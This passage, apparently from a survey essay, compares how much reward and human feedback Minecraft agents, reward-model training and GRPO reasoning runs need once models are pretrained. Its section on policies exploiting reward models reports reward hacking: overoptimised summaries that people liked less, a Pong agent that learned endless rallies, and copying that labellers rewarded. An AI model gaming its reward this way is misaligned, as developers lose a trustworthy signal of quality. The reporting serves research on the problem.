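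DreamerV3's controls were much simpler than VPT's. It could craft an item with a single action, while the VPT agent had to move materials around a menu with the mouse. The researchers also used a modified block-breaking rule from earlier work, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random has trouble holding a key down. Besides the image, DreamerV3 received an exact count of everything it carried and readings of its health, hunger and breath.

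These changes probably explain part of the contrast with VPT's failed run from random weights. In DreamerV3's version of the task, the policy-gradient method PPO also started from random weights but averaged 5.1 points per episode after 100 million steps. VPT used a close relative of PPO that couldn't learn to collect logs reliably with a mouse and keyboard, so VPT needed human videos at least partly because of the controls. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1 points, and none of the methods without a world model found a diamond.

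### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did not let their agent, Dreamer 4, practise in the game, because practice may be slow or dangerous when a half-trained agent controls a robot. Dreamer 4 instead used 2,541 hours of recordings from VPT's paid players, including their actions and a log of events such as crafting a furnace.

A network with two billion parameters first learned to predict future frames from past frames and actions. It then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 small tasks, which the researchers took from the event log. Finally, its policy trained on imagined episodes, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy.

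Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of 1,000 hour-long test episodes. A fixed script gave it the tasks in order, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks, so it did not have to work out the order itself.

The researchers also tested three agents that only imitated the players. One started from random weights, one from Gemma 3 (a pretrained model of text and images), and one from Dreamer 4's world model. All three followed the same script, and none found a diamond. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

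| Item | Imitation from random weights | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from the world model | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

Reward training inside the world model helped little with the early items, which the agent could already get by imitation, but it helped more with the later ones. It also reduced the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The full agent found seven diamonds, and the imitation agent with the same world model found none. Seven is a small number, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If the two agents were equally good, the chance that the full agent would find all seven is 1 in 128.

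### Why the three results do not form a ranking

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours with recorded actions | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions and events |
| Steps in the game | 14 to 17 billion | 100 million | None |
| Reward | Points for 15 kinds of item, more for later ones | One point for each of 12 items | Success at 20 tasks, from the event log |
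| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Single-action crafting and modified block breaking | Mouse and keyboard, with a script of tasks |
| Length of episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

VPT has by far the best success rate, but it took at least 140 times as many steps in the game as DreamerV3. DreamerV3 needed no videos and trained on one GPU for nine days, while VPT's imitation stage alone used 720 GPUs for the same time. But nobody has shown that DreamerV3 could find a diamond with a mouse and keyboard. Dreamer 4 had the longest episodes and was given the script, but it trained without any practice in the game.

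The fairest comparison is between Dreamer 4 and VPT before its reward training, since neither had practised in the game. In the Dreamer 4 tests, VPT's imitation policy made no wooden pickaxes. VPT trained on 70,000 hours of video, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4. Hafner and colleagues put the ratio at 100 because they count all 270,000 hours that the VPT project collected.

Newer agents find diamonds much more often. *EviCraft* (2026) tested current models under an easier and a harder set of conditions. Under the easier set, the "Flash" models reached a diamond in 76 to 94 percent of runs. Under the harder set, they made an iron pickaxe in 82 to 92 percent of runs but reached a diamond in only 32 to 40 percent, so the main difficulty was finding a diamond hidden underground. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72 percent of runs under the harder set.

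*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents whose goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, a much longer task than reaching a diamond. Each agent writes a short program, such as one that mines all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and reads a text report of the result. The agents don't see pixels or press keys. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, so a single decision replaced about 670 steps of mouse and keyboard control. This makes the game a different learning problem, because the agent never has to discover how to hold down a button.

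### Concepts or copied behaviour

VPT's success could have come from concepts the network learned from the videos or from the human behaviour it copied. The run from random weights can't distinguish between these explanations, because that network had neither the concepts nor the behaviour.

Other VPT results suggest that the benefit of pretraining came from behaviour. The early-game videos in step 4 were part of the 70,000 hours, so the network had already trained on them. Training on them again probably taught it few new concepts, but it did make the network play the game's opening moves more often. Reward training then reached about 25 points instead of 13, and the agent began to smelt iron. The penalty is further evidence, since it preserved the pretrained policy's choice of actions and the agent made little progress without it. This evidence is weaker, because training without the penalty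 may have damaged the network's features as well. Baker and colleagues also expected the benefit to come from behaviour, arguing that predicting video frames would give an agent only representations, while imitation would teach it to act and so help it explore.

But the VPT network learned more from the videos than its play showed. Its performance in the game levelled off a third of the way through pretraining, yet versions from later in pretraining did better than earlier ones after the researchers fine-tuned them on 420 hours of recordings of players building houses.

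Dreamer 4 gives stronger evidence that concepts helped. Two policies learned to imitate the same players. The one that started from random weights made an iron pickaxe in 0.6 percent of episodes, while the one that started from the world model did so in 16.9 percent. Learning to predict the game apparently made the same demonstrations much more useful, although the comparison is imperfect because the world model also trained on recordings that weren't used to train the other network.

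Most of that predictive knowledge did not require recorded actions. In a separate test, the researchers gave the world model all the video but only 100 hours of actions. Its image accuracy improved 85 percent as much as with the full set of actions on one measure, and just as much on another. The model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the Nether and the End, two other regions of the game that it had seen only in video without actions. However, these tests measured predicted images, and the agent that found diamonds had all the recorded actions.

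Imitation doesn't use reward, so the gain from 0.6 to 16.9 percent is also a saving in demonstrations rather than in reward. To measure a saving in reward, researchers could pretrain a network to predict Minecraft video without actions, attach a random policy, and count the rewarded steps it needs to find a diamond with a mouse and keyboard. None of the three projects reported such an experiment. Good features alone might not be enough, since a network that recognises trees perfectly but presses buttons at random would still almost never get its first log.

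## Reward models: how many human judgements are needed

A simple program can detect when a Minecraft agent picks up a diamond, but not whether a summary is faithful or an answer is helpful. People have to supply the reward for tasks like summarizing and answering questions, so their time limits how much feedback is available.

In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Paul Christiano explained why this kind of feedback takes more human work than ordinary labels. One set of labelled photographs can train any number of networks, but a judgement of an answer applies only to that answer, so people have to keep judging the new answers a question-answering system gives as it learns. Christiano suggested training what researchers now call a reward model, asking people about the most informative cases, and also using unlabelled data, as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning.

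### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons because people find it easier to choose the better of two attempts than to score each one consistently. Comparisons also remain usable as a system improves, while a scoring scale would need constant adjustment.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each attempt has a hidden score r, and that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B with probability

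P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Suppose programmers compare sorting programs A, B and C. Three out of four prefer A to B, and three out of four prefer B to C. These results fit the formula if A scores ln 3, or about 1.1, more than B, and B scores ln 3 more than C. A then scores about 2.2 more than C, so the formula predicts that nine out of ten programmers would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared the two.

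A reward model computes r from the attempt itself. Its loss on each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the person's choice. If it scores A at 2 and B at 1, it gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. Training raises the score of the preferred attempt and lowers the other, with a larger adjustment when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability.

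### Robots and Atari games, without pretraining

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a policy and a reward model together from scratch. As the agent practised, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair. They summed the predicted rewards within each clip before applying the formula, and assumed that people choose at random 10 percent of the time.

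On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. At five seconds each, the comparisons took just under an hour of human time. People also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed.

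The results were mixed on seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely scores because it rarely overtakes another car, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run.

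These agents received judgements on less than 1 percent of their experience, so a reward model can save a great deal of human time without any pretraining. However, the robot tasks' true rewards were simple formulas based on distances, positions and speeds, and 700 comparisons (at most about 700 bits) were enough to approximate them. A reward model for Atari has to work from screen images, which may be one reason eight times as many comparisons gave less consistent results.

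### Language models as the starting point

A reward model for text has to represent what the text means. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore built theirs from GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million weights, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They replaced its last layer with a new one that outputs a single score. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) says reward models are usually built this way because a language model already represents the meaning of text.

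Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to continue passages from novels, cheerfully in one task and with vivid description in another. Labellers chose the best of four continuations. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original for 88 percent of passages in the cheerful task and 86 percent in the descriptive one. Using 20,000 choices brought almost no further improvement, while using fewer than 5,000 gave worse results. Ziegler and colleagues pointed to earlier evidence that a network trained only to predict text can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labels. Needing so few labels is what we would expect if pretraining had already taught the model to tell cheerful writing from gloomy writing.

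Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, the model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time for posts from Reddit, a discussion site, and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Labellers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The researchers did not want the model to copy, but it may have learned to do so because the labellers rewarded it.

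A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit task with larger models and 64,832 comparisons. They trained the labellers carefully and checked their work throughout, which took thousands of hours of labelling. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on these comparisons, to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The 2019 study used about as many judgements, so the improvement came from other changes, such as better labelling and larger models.

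Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to almost any request a user might make. They built InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate, and ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the number of comparisons was between 200,000 and 1.2 million. These figures overstate the information, because many of the pairs follow from the others. Nine answers can be ranked in 9! ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits instead of 36. The researchers found that the reward model overfitted after one pass when they treated the pairs as separate examples.

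| Study | Starting point | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | No pretraining | 700 comparisons per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | No pretraining | 5,500 comparisons per game | Matched the true reward in some games |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | GPT-2 | 5,000 choices from four | Preferred to the original model 86 to 88% of the time |
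| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | GPT-2 | 60,000 choices from four | Mostly copied sentences |
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style models, up to 6.7 billion weights | 64,832 comparisons | Larger model preferred to human summaries about 65% of the time, allowing for length |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, up to 175 billion weights | 33,000 rankings, plus 13,000 written answers | Preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |

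The counts rise as the starting models improve, but the tasks also broadened, from making a robot run to answering nearly any question, and the studies measured success in different ways. The rise therefore doesn't show that pretraining increases the need for judgements. None of the language studies trained a reward model from random weights for comparison.

One InstructGPT result suggests that pretraining contributed a lot. The finished model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code, although the contractors had given it very little feedback on either. More than 96 percent of the training prompts were in English. The model could probably apply what it learned from them to other languages and code because pretraining had already connected these with English.

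### How many labels better pretraining can replace

A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes the reward model's starting point. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion weights on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 percent, so doubling the size helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. But a larger model has more capacity as well as more knowledge from pretraining, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

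In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. In it, the network learned to tell better texts from worse ones using millions of pairs from public websites. The pairs included popular and less popular answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and Wikipedia pages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on small datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

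With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage improved accuracy significantly for models with more than about a billion weights, but apparently not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less.

The extra training could teach the network either to rank texts or just to divide them into good and bad. On average, dividing them led to accuracy 5 percent higher than ranking did after 500 labelled pairs, and 2 percent higher after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggested that a detailed ranking of Stack Exchange answers conflicts with the ranking a new task needs, so the network has to unlearn the first ranking. A test on artificial data supported this explanation.

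In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) enlarged the extra stage to 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and used models with up to 72 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on one of three existing sets of judgements, which contain about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. The table gives the largest model's accuracy on four tests.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after WorldPM | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
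|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing correct code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 67.3% | 72.2% |
| Choosing correct mathematics | 69.9% | 77.2% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Rejecting well-written but wrong answers | 83.1% | 89.8% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Predicting chatbot users' preferences | 64.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% | 68.1% |

With WorldPM, 7,000 pairs gave better results than 100,000 pairs without it on 16 of the 18 tests of reward-model accuracy. WorldPM probably saves fewer labels than this more than tenfold difference suggests, because the sets also differ in quality and subject. The 7,000 pairs came from trained annotators, and even without WorldPM they gave better results than the 100,000 pairs on five of the tests.

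Both studies still needed human judgement, because every Stack Exchange pair depends on people's votes. They reduced only the number of judgements that had to be specially commissioned. With more training on votes, the WorldPM models kept getting better at spotting flawed answers, and the largest also improved on questions with a definite answer, but the models did not improve on tests of personal taste. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because people disagree about things such as how long an answer should be, so a model that learns to score short answers highly will do badly on a test whose judges prefer long ones.

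Askell and colleagues also tried pairs that need fewer votes, keeping the better human text in each Reddit pair and replacing the worse one with text from a language model. Training on these pairs helped more than training on the original pairs on a test of common sense, and somewhat more on a test of summaries. Both tests contain machine-written text, though, so the network may only have learned to recognise it.

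### Judgements without labellers

If a language model already has the concept of a correct or helpful answer, it might be able to supply the judgements itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for a set of labels that make sense together, according to the pretrained model. The score for a set of labels D is

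U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the method has to label four worked sums true or false. If the labels are correct, the model might assign each one a probability of 0.9 given the other three, and the log probabilities total 4 ln 0.9, or about −0.4. If the labels are random, the probability is nearer 0.5 and the total is about −2.8. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the method counts it as a contradiction if two different answers to the same question are both labelled true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or changes one label at a time. It always keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck.

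Fine-tuning on these labels matched fine-tuning on the correct labels in tests of common misconceptions and school mathematics. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, it did better than fine-tuning on crowdworkers' labels. Llama models supplied the labels in all three tests. The datasets had been public for years, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the answers.

Wen and colleagues also tried the method on a commercial system, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. Its scores were higher for chat and safety and lower for mathematics and code. But the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward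 models, so they don't directly show which assistant people would prefer.

The method failed on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no better than chance. Someone with an unusual preference still has to communicate it, through examples or a description. In the Claude experiment, the description was one sentence telling the model to judge which output was more helpful, harmless and honest.

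*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods. A few labels fit a huge number of possible rules, so a learner needs some way to choose among them. On this account, coherence favours rules that are simple to describe using the pretrained model. The search for labels is unsupervised, but the paper calls the complete training process semi-supervised.

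Some researchers have looked for preferences directly inside a base model. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) presents AlignEZ, which prompts a base model for helpful and harmful traits and has it produce pairs of better and worse answers. AlignEZ then finds directions in the model's internal features that are relevant to the difference and uses them to steer its behaviour. This improved performance by up to 19.9 percent across four tasks and four types of model. AlignEZ does not provide a reward for training, so the result is only indirect evidence that such a reward exists inside a base model.

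A simpler idea is to use the probability a language model assigns to a text as the text's reward. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with models trained to imitate human summaries. When the summaries came from their feedback-trained policies, this probability agreed with people's choices at most half the time, while the trained reward models agreed 62 percent of the time. Larger imitation models weren't reliably better. A pretrained model may contain information about which summary is good, but the probability it assigns to a summary is a poor measure of quality.

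### Christiano's caution

These experiments are relevant to an old hope in AI safety that unsupervised learning could give a system the same concepts people use. People could then use those concepts to state their goals instead of relying on feedback that only approximates what they want. In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano advised researchers not to rely on this. The concepts would have to be precise enough, closely match human concepts, and be in a format people could use to give commands. He saw little basis for assuming any of these, because nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like.

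He illustrated the difference with a system that recognises whether a scene contains a human. If the system learns to reproduce people's labels, a more capable version should reproduce them more accurately, including their mistakes. The hope was that unsupervised learning would identify which scenes "really" contain humans, even where people would get it wrong. He thought it was unclear what an unsupervised system would learn for a vaguer concept such as "good".

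Christiano expected unsupervised learning to make systems much more data-efficient, and he mentioned that it might provide features from which supervised fine-tuning would extract behaviour. Reward models built from language models work this way.

Later evidence suggests that the format of the concepts is less of an obstacle than he feared. Even with a carefully designed prompt, Wen and colleagues' base models often did no better than chance when asked directly for judgements. But searching for coherent labels was enough to elicit what the models had learned.

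Pretrained concepts can also be more accurate than the labellers' own judgements. In one of Wen's tests, people had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, and they were right about 60 percent of the time. The unsupervised method reached 80 percent, as did training on the correct answers. Christiano warned against counting on this kind of result, but here the answers could be checked because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Where there is no such fact to check, as with "good", it is hard to tell whether the model's concept is better than people's or just different.

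### When a policy exploits its reward model

The concepts' precision is a more serious problem, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever gets a high score. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against the same early reward model and let some move further than others from the original model. At first, people liked the summaries more as the predicted reward rose. With further training, the predicted reward kept rising but people liked the summaries less, an effect called overoptimisation.

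Selection is part of the explanation. Suppose each summary's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary equally. Then about half of the highest-scoring summaries' apparent advantage is error. If the errors are well behaved, this only makes the gains smaller than they look. Quality generally falls only if the policy produces unusual text on which the reward model is badly wrong, which can happen because the labellers judged only a narrow range of summaries.

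The usual defence resembles the penalty that kept the Minecraft agent close to its pretrained policy. The policy π earns

R = r − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

for an output y, where π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1. If training makes an output 100 times as likely as it was under π₀, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. This defence depends on pretraining, since staying close to a random network would be of no use.

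Another defence is to keep asking for judgements as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. In the 2019 summary experiments, people preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback to the one whose feedback was all collected at the start for about 65 percent of texts, though both used 60,000 choices. For the two style tasks, the timing of feedback made no clear difference. The number of judgements needed therefore depends partly on how far reinforcement learning will move the policy from the texts people have already judged.

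Better pretraining may make a reward model harder to exploit. A reward model with 6.7 billion weights scored the original summary higher than one that swapped the people's roles 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for a model with 1.3 billion. But the larger model was still biased towards length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues found that as their models trained on more votes, they became steadily better at rejecting polished but faulty answers and tended to rely less on length. However, these tests used fixed sets of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and learns from any reward model mistake that raises its score.

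## Reasoning models: the same reward on different base models

In mathematics and programming, researchers can often avoid a reward model and its mistakes by using a short program to check the final answer or test the code. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. Someone still has to supply the problems and their answers. But the same check works for any base model, so researchers can keep the reward fixed, change the base model and see how much the outcome depends on pretraining.

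### Comparing answers within a group

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and uses the group's average reward as the estimate. The advantage of answer i, which sets the direction and size of its update, is

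Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r is the list of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets 4 right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the 4 correct answers and lowers it in the other 12. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

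As in the Thinking Machines runs, a group in which every answer fails produces no update, because every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed. At a success rate of 1 percent, most groups of 16 fail completely, but at 15 percent only about 7 percent do. Some versions of GRPO, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This makes the updates more useful, but the model still has to generate the groups that the filter discards.

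GRPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch of answers. It maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the current probability of the output divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the answer was good, the policy gets no further credit once the probability has risen by 20 percent. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy, like the one in the Minecraft experiments, completes the formula.

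### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base without first fine-tuning it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

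Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 steps produced the 5.3 million episodes counted earlier. The steps covered about 208,000 different questions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics contest, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the model's most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

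The model's answers grew longer during training, and it more often reconsidered its earlier steps. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens. Some of the gain therefore came from allowing more computation per answer.

The base model could already solve 15.6 percent of the contest problems before reinforcement learning, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures from the first step.

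DeepSeek also tried reward training on a smaller base model, one of Alibaba's open Qwen models with 32 billion weights. After more than 10,000 steps, the model solved 47.0 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek then tried distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. It fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced by its larger model, and this version solved 72.6 percent. The smaller model could evidently learn to solve more of these problems, but it did not discover how from a comparable amount of reward. Distillation still depended on reward, since the larger model had learned its reasoning from millions of rewarded attempts.

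### Two models play Countdown

The two DeepSeek runs differ in model size as well as pretraining. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models learned to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

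Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, with four attempts at each puzzle, Qwen solved about 60 percent and Llama about 30 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviors: checking results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

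To test whether the habits mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display them, a step they called priming. In a separate test, they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, selected either for containing the habits or for mostly lacking them. After each preparation, they gave Llama the same reward training as before.

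| Llama's preparation | Result after reward training |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions that show backtracking, alone or with other habits | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Solutions with the habits but only wrong answers | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | About 30 to 35% |
| Web pages with many of the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
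| Web pages with few of them | Limited improvement |

The placeholder text shows that longer answers alone did not help, and the wrong solutions show that Llama did not need to copy correct ones. The web pages are the closest test of pretraining, because a larger Qwen model had rewritten both sets of pages in the same format, so they differed mainly in how often the habits appeared.

This is good evidence that what a model reads before reward training can determine how much it gains from a given amount of reward. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because Llama probably already knew how to add and multiply. It lacked a tendency to go back and try something else, and Gandhi and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in successful attempts. The experiment compared final scores, so it doesn't show whether an unprimed Llama would ever have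 caught up, or how many more attempts it would have needed.

### Training on one problem

If a base model already has useful habits, it may take very few problems to bring them out. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) tested training on a single problem. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of training with training on a large set of problems. They mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had pretrained specially for mathematics, and tested it mainly on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on one problem with a correct answer raised the model's accuracy by 26.0 percentage points, while training on the large set raised it by 29.1.

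The reduction is in problems and answers, not in attempts, because the model works on the same problem repeatedly and every attempt gets a score. If each step used 512 attempts, as DeepSeek's did, 100 steps would still require 51,200 rewarded episodes. People would have far fewer questions to write, but the amount of computation may not fall at all.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. A synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. Training on one problem also produced better results than training on larger datasets across various reasoning tests.

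A model can't learn much mathematics, let alone biology, from one problem, so it must have had most of the relevant ability beforehand. When Shao and colleagues repeated one-example training on ten models, it consistently helped the Qwen models but rarely helped the Llama models or OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao's group then tested how bad the reward could get before the gains disappeared. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule that decided whether a response earned a 1 or a 0. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

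| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics, but they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Taken at face value, this result implies that most of the improvement on this test required no feedback.

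The gains depended heavily on the base model. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models in the study improved with every type of reward except random rewards, even with incorrect rewards. The Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. The two OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

The incorrect rewards are easier to explain. Shao and colleagues suggested that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. A model also has to finish its reasoning and state an answer clearly to match any label, right or wrong.

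It is harder to explain why random rewards work. The reason can't simply be that most of a good model's answers, and so most of the rewarded ones, are right. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which penalises the unrewarded answers, and most of those are right too. On average, the pushes up and down should cancel.

Clipping upsets this balance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model generated it. If later updates raise that probability above 0.6, clipping blocks further pushes up but not pushes down, so it tends to fall back. Below 0.4, clipping blocks only further pushes down, so the probability tends to rise. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. The lower limit of 0.68 still applies, so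 the probability tends to rise again if it falls below that. Over many updates, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

When Shao's group removed the clipping, in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance. The bias probably matters less in some other training runs. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reward stage of R1, a later model from the same base as R1-Zero, which made the range so wide that clipping would rarely apply.

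### What the random reward strengthened

Before reward training, 65 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6 percent.

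If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by only about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Some of the rest may have come from other changes, such as less repetition. But Shao and colleagues also raised the model's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, by making it begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python. The same statement lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, because these models wrote code that did not help.

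When a prompt, which uses no reward, recovers most of what reward training appeared to teach, the training has mainly selected among things the model could already do. In another instance of this, Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, greatly lowered the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain from reward training came from the models getting used to the template, which only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to about the score it had without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that papers reported, beginning with those of Shao's group, with official or standardised results for the same models. They argued that a model trained on reward should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

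### Problems the models had seen before

Another explanation for the Qwen results is that the models' training data may have included the test problems. To test this, Wu's group gave base models the first 60 percent of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
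| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

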